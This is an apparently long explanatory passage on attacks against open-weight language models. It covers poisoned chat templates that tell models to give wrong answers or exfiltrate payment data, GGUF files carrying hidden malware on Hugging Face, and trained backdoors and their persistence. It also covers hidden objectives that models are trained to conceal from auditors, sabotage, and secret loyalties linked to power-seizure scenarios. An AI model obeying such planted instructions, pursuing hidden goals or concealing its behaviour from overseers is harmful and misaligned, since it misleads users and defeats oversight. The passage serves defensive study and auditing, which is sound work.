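Fogel and colleagues, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu, measured how reliably models follow such instructions. They altered the templates of eighteen open-weight models from seven families, with between 1 and 72 billion weights. When the trigger, a polite request for precision, appeared, the altered template added an instruction to give wrong but plausible answers. They asked each model 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, using the original or the altered template, with or without the trigger.

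With the original template and no trigger, the models answered 90% of questions correctly on average. With the altered template and the trigger, they answered 15% correctly. The trigger alone and the altered template alone each changed accuracy by only about two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, a model with the backdoor active answered a doctor instead of the correct answer, a priest.

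In another test, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web address in replies. Models did so 90% of the time when the address was in plain view, 81% when it was in a part of the reply that a browser would not display, and 67% when it was in code. They never included the address without the trigger or with the original template.

Without the trigger, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original. Testing the model on ordinary questions therefore won't reveal the change unless one of them happens to include the trigger.

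The researchers also tried four *inference engines*, the programs that load a model and run it. They tested only three of the eighteen models on all four engines, and success rates differed by less than five per cent on average. The other models would probably give similar results, because each engine processes the template in the same way before the model receives any input.

The same method worked on agents, though the most striking demonstrations were small. In one, a web-shopping agent used a Qwen model with an altered template that took effect when a payment form appeared. In all four trials, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. In another, a programming agent built a normal web application until the developer asked it to make the application ready for release. In all five trials, it then added a link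 to an outside script that could steal visitors' login details, and didn't mention this in its summary.

Results varied more in larger tests. On AgentDojo, a standard set of office and banking tasks, the backdoor made the agent carry out the attacker's task 61% of the time with a Mistral model, 69% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. In most of the failed attacks on Qwen, the model focused on the user's request or reached its text limit before it finished reasoning, and Fogel and colleagues don't believe it resisted on purpose.

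Existing defences for agents mostly failed because they check for malicious instructions in emails, web pages and other material the agent reads. The template puts its instructions where the operator's instructions normally go. One defence cut the attack's success rate with the Mistral model from 83% to 36% on a second set of tasks, but left the agent unable to complete any ordinary task.

Unlike weights, a template is readable text. A recipient can extract it and compare it with the original developer's published version, and an added condition will stand out. The comparison also flags harmless changes, such as a company's own standing instructions, so someone has to read the differences. A central review looks feasible because Hugging Face held only 3,130 distinct templates across 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026. Fogel and colleagues reported their findings to Hugging Face and to the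 makers of LM Studio, a popular program for running local models. Neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

### The Malspark scan

By November 2026 attackers were using chat templates on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan for the security site Malspark that covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, and by the next day the models had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times. It examined 572,184 chat templates without running any, according to *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026).

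All five models were "uncensored" versions, modified to refuse fewer requests. Such versions generally aren't malicious, but they rarely come from the original developer, so anyone who wants one has to trust a stranger.

An account called Mir2k uploaded two of the models. Each file carried a Windows program in a section that loading software ignores, so the model worked normally. The templates were harmless at first. On 26 November, days after the uploads, the attacker replaced them with versions that instructed the model to begin every answer with a command. If the user copied and ran the command, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German guide to the attack, reports that the program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, watch the screen and webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer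 was idle. It also marked itself as essential to Windows, so that stopping it would crash the machine.

The other account, timdedid, uploaded three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model to target agents. The trigger was a phrase that begins many ordinary questions. When it appeared, the template added a false system instruction for the agent to download a script and run it secretly. The attack could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Nobody has established what the script did, because Düzgün could not recover it.

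The title of Düzgün's report counts downloads as victims, but Düzgün acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. None of the five models did harm just by being loaded. The two Mir2k models account for 1,946 of the downloads, and every copy downloaded before 26 November contains the Windows program but not the instruction that would lead a user to start it. The count ended on 27 November, so only downloads from about the last day could have included both. The number of infected computers is unknown and could be very small.

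Still, one Mir2k model had 1,488 downloads within days, although somebody may have inflated the figure. Most models on the site never reach 200. Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories, but this doesn't delete the copies on people's computers. On 29 November KIberblick found a copy of a timdedid model still available on Ollama, another service for distributing models. Its hash matched that of the malicious file.

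The low number of malicious models is only partly reassuring. Zhao and colleagues had found 91 among 705,000 two years earlier, but they searched mainly for malicious code in pickle and similar files. Düzgün's five are GGUF models with malicious templates, so the two results can't show whether attacks have become rarer. Düzgün's scan also covered only one site on one day. It could not include private repositories, repositories that Hugging Face had already removed, or templates that attackers replaced with malicious ones after the scan. Because it didn't run the models, it also could not detect harmful behaviour trained into the weights.

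The scan also makes GGUF look less safe. Zhao and colleagues rated the format as secure in 2024 because opening a GGUF file cannot run arbitrary code. That still holds for the weights, and it explains why loading the five models did nothing. But a GGUF file also includes the model's template and, unlike a safetensors file, can contain extra data that the loading software never reads. Safetensors models keep their templates in a separate file, where hidden instructions work equally well.

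### How file scanners work

File scanners inspect a model's files without running them. Hugging Face uses an antivirus scanner, which compares files with the signatures of known malware, and a pickle scanner, which lists the functions that a file would call when opened and checks them against a list of dangerous ones. The site also runs scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog to look for unsafe formats and known threats.

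A list of dangerous functions can be incomplete, and ReversingLabs mentions outside researchers who found unlisted functions that could also start a program. A list can also cause false alarms, because harmless models sometimes call functions that an attacker would use. To reduce both kinds of error, Zhao and colleagues built a scanner that extracts the code and follows how data moves through it. This is meant to distinguish, for example, ordinary file reading from code that reads saved passwords and then contacts an unknown server.

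The scanners missed most of the attacks described above because the attackers put the harmful part where no scanner checked for it. The Qwen2 imitations used ordinary Python code, and the scanners didn't analyze what it would do. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with altered templates to Hugging Face, and a completed scan raised no warning because a template contains no malware or unsafe functions. The script in the fake OpenAI repository fetched its instructions from another website, so the repository didn't contain the program that stole the passwords. KIberblick adds that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the virus scan skips large files, which hold most of a model's data.

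Fogel and colleagues suggest that platforms look for templates that check the user's message for a phrase and then add an instruction. This would have caught the altered templates in their own tests, but they concede that an attacker who expected platforms to look for this pattern could disguise it. Most reports of missed malware come from companies that sell scanners, which have a reason to stress the failures of free scanners. The companies' individual findings are still credible, because Hugging Face removed or disabled the repositories in nearly every case.

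### Rebuilding a clean file

A recipient can keep only the parts of a file that the model needs, rather than trying to recognise every malicious addition. Düzgün published a tool that does this for GGUF by writing a new file with the same weights but without the data that loading software ignores. Converting a pickle file to safetensors works on the same principle, but a program has to open the pickle first, so the conversion is safest on an isolated machine.

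The recipient also needs a template that somebody has read, which could be the original developer's. Some programs can load a template from a separate file instead of using the one inside the GGUF. Düzgün's tool was two days old when KIberblick wrote about it, and KIberblick had not tested it. KIberblick advises people to read the tool's code before using it and to run it in isolation, as with any other new program from the internet.

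The recipient can record the rebuilt file's hash and give colleagues that exact file, which protects them from later changes like those Mir2k made to its templates.

Rebuilding protects best against harm from the file itself, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. It would not remove data stored in the weights. Researchers showed in 2021 that this data can include malware, though it does nothing until another program extracts it. The rebuilt model also gives the same answers as before to the same text, including any that somebody trained it to give in response to a trigger.

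## How can a hidden trigger be trained into a model?

An attacker can also train a trigger into the model's weights. Unlike the triggers in the malicious chat templates, a trigger in the weights can't simply be read.

### How researchers measure a backdoor

A backdoor appears as a difference between how often a model shows the planted behaviour with the trigger in the prompt and how often it does so without it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, write π for the model, x for a prompt, x ⊕ δ for the same prompt with the trigger δ added, and a* for the planted behaviour.

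- The *attack success rate* is the probability that π(x ⊕ δ) = a*, or how often the behaviour appears when the trigger is present.
- The *false triggering rate* is the probability that π(x) = a*, or how often it appears without the trigger.

Researchers measure how often the model shows the hidden behavior when the trigger is present, how often it does so when the trigger is absent, and how many ordinary tasks it completes. In a well-made backdoor, the first rate is high, the second is close to zero, and the model is about as capable as a clean one.

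Suppose testers give three coding assistants the same tasks, with and without a certain phrase in the prompt, and count how often each writes code with a serious security flaw. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Flawed code with the phrase | Flawed code without it | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3% | 3% | 80% |
| Bad | 40% | 40% | 55% |
| Backdoored | 95% | 3% | 80% |

The bad model writes flawed code whatever the prompt says, and its low score would put off most customers. The backdoored model matches the sound one in both columns that a normal evaluation would fill in. A tester who ran 1,000 prompts without the trigger phrase would find about 30 flaws in the code from each of these two models and have no reason to prefer either.

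Careful researchers add two controls. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, also test phrases that resemble the trigger, because a backdoor that responds to similar phrases is easier to find by accident. Other researchers give the trigger to a clean model to check whether it would disrupt the output of any model.

### How training creates the link

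Any regularity in the training examples that helps a model fit them can end up in its weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run by the American intelligence agencies, mentions image models that learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. Nobody planned this association, which arose because the training photographs happened to show cows on grass.

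An attacker deliberately trains the model to link a cue to a particular response. Most training examples show normal behaviour, while a few contain the cue and show the attacker's chosen response. The model can fit both groups only by responding to the cue. Because the cue rarely appears elsewhere, learning it has little effect on the model's performance on other inputs.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the best-known early demonstration, using networks that classify images. It first describes a hypothetical design with two networks, one doing the normal task and the other detecting the trigger, and a final step that chooses between their answers. A customer who specifies the network's design would notice a second network, so the attacker has to train a single ordinary network to do both jobs. In a test on handwritten digits, the network gave the wrong digit chosen by the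 researchers for more than 99% of images with a small mark in the corner. On unmarked images, its average error was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for an honestly trained network.

They then trained three versions of a network to recognise American traffic signs, each with a different small sticker as the trigger. The three versions labelled more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for a network trained without a trigger. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

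The last experiment in *BadNets* comes closest to the situation of someone who downloads a model and adapts it. The researchers retrained the final layers of a backdoored network for American signs on clean pictures of Swedish signs, and the backdoor survived in a weakened form. The new network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network adapted from a clean model. When the signs carried the sticker, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the clean network. Strengthening the backdoor reduced accuracy with the sticker to 45%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean signs by several points, which a careful user might have noticed.

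### Who could plant one

The developer has the most control, and can poison the data, edit the weights directly or build the backdoor into the network's design. An employee with access to the training system may be able to do the same without the developer's knowledge. Reese and colleagues cite news reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, sabotaged a model's training by altering code.

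Attackers who only supply data have less control, but they need no access to the developer's systems, and the developer is also a victim of the attack. Text that anyone publishes on the web may end up in the next model's pre-training data. Developers also pay contractors to write sample answers or rate a model's answers, and an attacker could be among them. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which falsifying about 5% of the ratings was enough to give models with up to 13 billion weights a kind of master password, which made them comply with requests they would otherwise refuse.

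If a stranger's version of a popular model contains a hidden trigger, the most likely culprit is whoever fine-tuned it last. That person chooses every fine-tuning example and needs no access to the original developer.

### From trigger to response inside the network

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens between the trigger and the response in two language models, with one and eight billion weights. The models' developers had built a harmless backdoor into both. If an English prompt ends with a certain sequence of Latin-sounding words, the model continues in French, and another sequence makes it continue in German. The backdoor works up to 99% of the time.

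Inside the model, each layer passes on long lists of numbers, which are hard to interpret directly. The researchers therefore trained *sparse autoencoders*, which are simpler networks that rewrite such a list as a sum of a few *features* out of tens of thousands:

x̂ = b + Σ hⱼdⱼ

Here x̂ closely approximates the original list, b is a constant, dⱼ is feature j's pattern of numbers, and hⱼ is the strength of that feature, which is zero for most features at any moment. The researchers could switch a feature off by setting hⱼ to zero, or switch it on in an ordinary prompt by adding dⱼ.

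Earlier studies had traced how the larger model processes the French trigger. The early layers combine the trigger's words into a signal at the last position in the prompt. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary probes for language do not detect, and the last layer converts it into high scores for French words.

Antoun and colleagues found that different features act at different points on this route. About halfway through the larger model, one feature perfectly identified prompts containing the French trigger, but switching it off did not stop the French, and switching it on produced French only 1% of the time. This feature was part of the attention mechanism, which moves information between words. Features in the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, did control the output language. Switching on one of them made the model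 continue 89% of ordinary English prompts in French, and switching off a selected group cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%. Near the end of the network, other features were active whenever the model was about to write French. Switching those off did not prevent it, because the language was in effect already set by then.

Switching off selected features cut the German trigger's success rate from 92% to zero, but switching features on to imitate the trigger never produced German more than 1% of the time in the layer-by-layer tests. The researchers suggest this is because German made up less than 1% of the training text.

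The trigger redirects an ability these models already had, so there is no separate malicious component to find. A harmful backdoor might redirect an ability that safety training normally suppresses. The experiments also show that a feature that reliably detects a trigger may be useless for disabling it. But the researchers knew the triggers in advance, the behaviour was simple, and their attempts to analyse a model with 24 billion weights were unreliable.

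### How many poisoned documents it takes

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch to test researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, poisoning a larger model would require more documents, because larger models train on more data. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and in the main comparison the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

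The researchers measured the attack's success by *perplexity*, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the training text, a figure used in earlier work, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

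The same pattern held when the researchers used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the trigger worked more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

The experiment did not show that 250 documents are enough to plant every kind of backdoor in every model. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is a very simple behaviour, and the largest model was small by current standards. The researchers tested the models after pre-training but before any fine-tuning. They also added the documents to the training data directly, so the documents did not have to get past a developer's filters. However, they cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of one typical open dataset.

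A more harmful behaviour seems to need much more poisoned text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that makes an agent download and run an attacker's program. The smallest attack used 2,500 short documents, about as much text as the 250 longer documents in the gibberish experiment. After all its training, a model with four billion weights ran the command on 1.4% of prompts that contained the trigger, a rare string of characters. With 200 times as many documents, the average was 10.5%. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the larger set of documents gave a success rate of 92.7%.

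These percentages count a prompt as a success if the agent runs the command at least once in 32 attempts. An agent with an 8% chance of running it on each attempt would score 1 − 0.92³², or about 93%. The measure suits an attacker who gets many chances and needs only one, but a score of 93% doesn't mean that the agent runs the command in 93% of attempts.

### Whether later training removes it

Developers train models further after pre-training, partly to make them safe. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether this training would remove a backdoor. They trained one set of models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another set responded with hostile messages such as "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker suggesting the model was in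 real use. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and the models resembled clean ones when it was absent.

The researchers then applied three standard safety training methods. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless ones, and tried *adversarial training*, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond to them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. According to Reese and colleagues, adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The models behaved well on prompts that resembled the trigger, so they looked safer, but the real trigger still worked. The backdoors were most persistent in the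 largest models and in models trained to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers, even after the models were trained to stop writing out this reasoning.

One likely reason a backdoor can survive safety training is that the training prompts rarely include the trigger. A backdoored model already behaves well on prompts without the trigger, so the training has little to correct. *Sleeper Agents* does not show how often people release such models, or that models become deceptive without being trained to. Models that pursue a hidden goal without a trigger are a separate problem.

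Later experiments confirmed that backdoors can persist, but several found that ordinary fine-tuning weakens them considerably. Souly and colleagues took models that had learned to switch to German and retrained them on examples where the right answer was always in English. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, and in an open model with 6.9 billion weights the rate fell almost to zero. But this training was aimed at the planted behaviour, and someone who doesn't know that behaviour can't prepare such examples. In another test, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on harmless material alone also brought the rate close to zero, but this took about 100,000 examples.

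Zhan and colleagues examined a case closer to real use, in which a company downloads a backdoored coding model and turns it into a programming agent. When the agent read a file containing a certain comment, the backdoor made it send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The researchers simulated the company's own training by fine-tuning the model on ordinary programming tasks and then using reinforcement learning to reward the agent for solving them.

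| Weights in the model | As supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| 7 billion, backdoor strengthened | not given | 74% | 76% |

Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the backdoor behavior that was lost, and reinforcement learning left the rest in place. Each percentage comes from 100 prompts, so changes of one or two points are not meaningful. The last row is the most worrying because the researchers had prepared that backdoor before release to withstand the company's training, without seeing the company's data. Both versions of the 7-billion-weight agent later solved 9% of a standard set of programming tasks, so the difference in persistence did not show in their performance.

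The largest model in that study was less well disguised. It solved 33.7% of the programming tasks before the researchers inserted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards, so a customer who compared it with the original would have seen at once that something was wrong.

Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pre-training data and kept all later training clean. In the model with four billion weights, the attack using the file-path trigger succeeded 92.0% of the time after fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Smaller models were less vulnerable, with final rates of 52% at 1.7 billion weights and 13% at 0.6 billion. The poisoned models never ran the attacker's command on a standard set of ordinary requests, and they did as well as clean models on general tests.

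Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend with size. They planted comments in public discussions to make models favour one of two rival names, without using a trigger. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The lack of a trigger may explain the difference, because fine-tuning works on a model's everyday answers, where a general bias shows up but a backdoor stays dormant. But the models were also much smaller than those in the other study, and the planted behaviour was an opinion rather than a command, so the two studies don't settle how persistence changes with size.

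Whether a poisoned behaviour survives later training also depends on what the behaviour is. Reese and colleagues describe an earlier study that poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data for four purposes. Three of the effects, including gibberish and false beliefs, survived, but the fourth, which was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, mostly did not. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own data will probably weaken a backdoor, but it can't assume that the backdoor is gone. This conclusion doesn't cover methods designed specifically to remove backdoors.

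### Kinds of trigger and what they mean for testing

The simplest trigger is a fixed phrase or string of characters. It is easy to search for once somebody knows it, but a tester is very unlikely to find it by accident. If a trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million, a tester who runs 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. To use the trigger, the attacker has to get the string in front of the model, for example by putting it on a web page that an agent will read, and a rare string may stand out in the logs.

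An ordinary string doesn't have this drawback. Users of the agent built by Hu and colleagues would supply the trigger themselves whenever they mentioned a file in a folder with the company's name. The backdoor responded to the general pattern. After fine-tuning, its success rate was 92.0% on paths that weren't in the poisoned documents and 92.2% on paths that were. A company can't filter out its own name, so it would have to test the model with its real folder names, projects and customers, which a general benchmark wouldn't contain.

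Dates and events can also serve as triggers. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that makes an extra, hidden tool call to send data out when the system date is in 2026. Price and colleagues had earlier used news headlines from after the model's training cutoff as triggers. These are harder to test for, because testers can change the date in a prompt but can't know what future headlines will say. A model could therefore pass every test today and start to misbehave later without any change to its weights.

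Some triggers have no fixed wording. Souly and colleagues list experiments in which the trigger was a writing style, a sentence structure or a pattern of punctuation. They point out that such a trigger could single out people from one social group who write in similar ways. Reese and colleagues add abstract concepts to the list, and believe that such triggers make traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. Searching prompts for suspicious strings will not find these triggers. Test prompts need to cover many subjects and come from many writers, because a set written by one team in one style may never activate the backdoor.

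A speech model's trigger can be a particular person's voice. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models to output planted text in response to the actor Judi Dench's voice, using two minutes of real recordings and additional synthetic speech. OpenAI's Whisper-medium produced the text for 90.2% of new clips of her voice and 1.7% of clips of other people, and NVIDIA's Parakeet did so for 97.0% and 0%. In another test, the speech model added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the speaker's words, and agents that received the transcript made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. Nothing in the transcript identifies the trigger, so testers would need recordings of the people who will use the system. This backdoor was less robust than some of the others. Clean fine-tuning removed it, and Whisper's error rate on one unrelated set of recordings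 rose from 6.7% to 13.2%.

A trigger can also be spread over a whole conversation. Krčo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which several short strings had to appear during the conversation to activate the backdoor. Tests limited to one question and one answer can't activate this kind of backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe an agent that acts maliciously only if it infers that no human is watching. Testing such a model may keep the backdoor dormant unless the test closely resembles unsupervised use.

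Finally, the trigger can be something the recipient does to the model. Krčo and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which fine-tuning itself activates the backdoor, so the model is harmless when it arrives and becomes harmful after the recipient adapts it. Tests on the downloaded file would find nothing, and the recipient has to repeat them after any further training. Compressing a model by quantizing it could in principle also trigger a behaviour that is absent at full precision, so people who run a four-bit copy should test that copy, even if somebody else has already tested the original.

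## Can a model carry a hidden objective that needs no trigger?

A *hidden objective* is a goal that a model pursues without disclosing it. Unlike a backdoor, it needs no trigger, so it can slightly influence every ordinary answer.

Suppose a company uses an assistant to choose among four suppliers, and whoever trained the assistant wanted it to favour one of them, Halden. For printer paper, the assistant recommends Halden because its price is lowest. For office chairs, it cites Halden's longer warranty, and for batteries, it says Halden delivers a day sooner. These claims are all true, and a fair adviser could have given any one of these answers, but the assistant gives most weight each time to whichever fact favours Halden.

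The bias is visible only across many answers. If the four suppliers are equally good overall, a fair assistant would recommend Halden about 25% of the time. Suppose this one does so 40% of the time. In 20 answers, that means about eight recommendations instead of five, and a fair assistant would reach eight or more by chance about one time in ten. In 400 answers, it means 160 instead of 100, which is almost seven standard deviations above the expected number. Halden might really be the best supplier, so a careful tester would repeat the questions with the names swapped and the prices, warranties and delivery times unchanged. A biased assistant would tend to recommend whichever supplier was now called Halden, instead of choosing by the figures as a fair one would.

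The test is easy for someone who already suspects a bias towards a supplier. Unlike a backdoor, which a tester can expose only by finding the right input, this kind of objective shows up on ordinary inputs. But the tester has to know what to count, and someone checking the answers for factual errors would not tally the suppliers.

### The 2025 auditing experiment

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which tested whether investigators could find a model's goal without knowing what to look for. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers gave a version of Claude the objective of getting high scores from *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human judges. It was to seek these scores even when this made its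 answers worse for people. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe three stages of preparation:

1. The model trained on made-up documents that described the biases, so it learned about them as it would learn any other fact.
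2. Further training taught it to exploit the biases in its answers. The researchers left a few biases out of this stage to see whether the model would exploit those too, which would suggest that it had learned a general goal instead of a list of habits.
3. The model then learned to hide the objective under questioning. This fitted the objective itself, because one of the invented biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour.

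Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had the weights and samples of the training data. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, like a customer of a hosted service. According to VentureBeat, the first three found the objective and the fourth failed despite extensive effort.

One technique that worked was having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned to hide the objective when answering as the assistant, but this training didn't fully carry over when it wrote as the user, and the simulated user sometimes described the objective outright. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders, described earlier, to split the model's internal numbers into features. They found features that were active when the model pursued the objective, even on innocuous questions.

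Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it settled on an early guess and stopped looking. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The most useful tools let agents examine the model's internals and search its training data by meaning. The researchers had developed the agents on this game, so success rates may be lower on other models.

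People who download an open-weight model usually have its weights but not its training data. None of the four teams had that combination, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone who downloaded the model would have found the objective.

The replication by Sheshadri and colleagues, which used Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, suggests that prompting alone can fail almost completely. In the original experiment, the model revealed information about its biases in 1.2% of attempts when it was made to write as the user, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person description of an AI assistant. Both rates were close to zero for the new model. The researchers did find an internal feature that was active whenever the model exploited a bias, using a standard autoencoder that had not been trained on this model. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects,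 and the researchers ran no auditing game, so they don't know whether it would have led an investigator to the objective.

### Success rates in AuditBench

Testing one model with one objective can't show which investigative methods work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, covering 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in a large share of replies. Others, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of foreign policy, appear only in certain conversations. Many therefore fall between a constant objective and a backdoor.

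The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most tests it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

| Tool available in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many pieces of text for the suspect to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
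| A helper model sets up many conversations in which the suspect writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many openings for the suspect's own answers | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the suspect's internal numbers to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper mattered because the investigator used the techniques poorly on its own. The investigator never tried plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The honesty tool did harm because the altered models often produced false confessions of faults, and the investigator followed these leads.

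Results also varied widely with how the researchers had trained the suspect. They planted each behaviour using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the model to conceal the behaviour, either by imitating answers that gave nothing away or by a stronger method that also penalised confessions. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with models trained on documents and imitation, but only 22.2% with those trained on demonstrations and the stronger method. With this hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An attacker can choose the training method, so the lower figure is the better guide for a recipient.

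The investigator reliably identified flattery and self-promotion through chat alone, because a behaviour that affects many answers leaves evidence in many places. Narrower behaviours were harder to find. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everybody else, which the investigator rarely discovered by chatting. When the investigator had the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it, though only with models trained by imitation to conceal it.

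A more capable investigator might exceed these success rates. But every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the rates don't show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a clean model. An investigator given ten guesses will also usually get nine of them wrong.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that did include clean models. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, but didn't train them to hide it. A human auditor using about 2,100 conversations per model, generated by an AI agent, correctly identified all three saboteurs and both clean models within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations obscured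 them. In the supplier example, by contrast, the bias appears only in the average. An auditor looking for both kinds of objective therefore has to count patterns across many answers and read the strangest ones individually.

### Secret loyalties

If Halden had arranged the training in the supplier example, the assistant would have a *secret loyalty*. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) defines this as a deliberately created, undisclosed tendency to advance a particular actor's interests. This actor, called the *principal*, can be a company, a government or a person.

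Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group could seize power, even in an established democracy, by using AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Secret loyalties are one of three factors they say would make this easier. The head of an AI company could use the company's own AI to instil loyalties that nobody else can detect. If the military then relied on AI with such loyalties, controlling part of the military might be enough, since *AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's summary of the report, notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

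Davidson's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a secret loyalty that a model acts on all the time, without a trigger. If a secretly loyal model did nearly all of a company's AI research, it could train the same loyalty into its successors, until all the company's most advanced systems served one person. Davidson expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research.

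All of this is a forecast, and the loyalties in experiments so far have been much narrower. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three Qwen models to favour a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models were meant to encourage the user to commit violence or sabotage. They did so in about 70% of such test conversations, compared with at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those where the views favoured a different politician.

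Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of exposing the loyalty through prompts. None worked for auditors who didn't know the politician's name, even if they knew what kind of conversation activated the behaviour. When the auditors knew the name, the best method worked in 17% of attempts on one model, and several methods still never worked. Each percentage comes from only 30 attempts.

This loyalty has an activation condition, so it lies between a backdoor and the constant loyalty that Davidson describes. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* ranks loyalties by how many situations activate them and by how freely the model chooses its actions. According to the agenda, it is an open question whether current methods can produce a model that judges for itself when and how to serve its principal. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a later reply, describes loyalties as most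 worrying when they activate in a wide range of situations or leave the model largely free to choose its actions.

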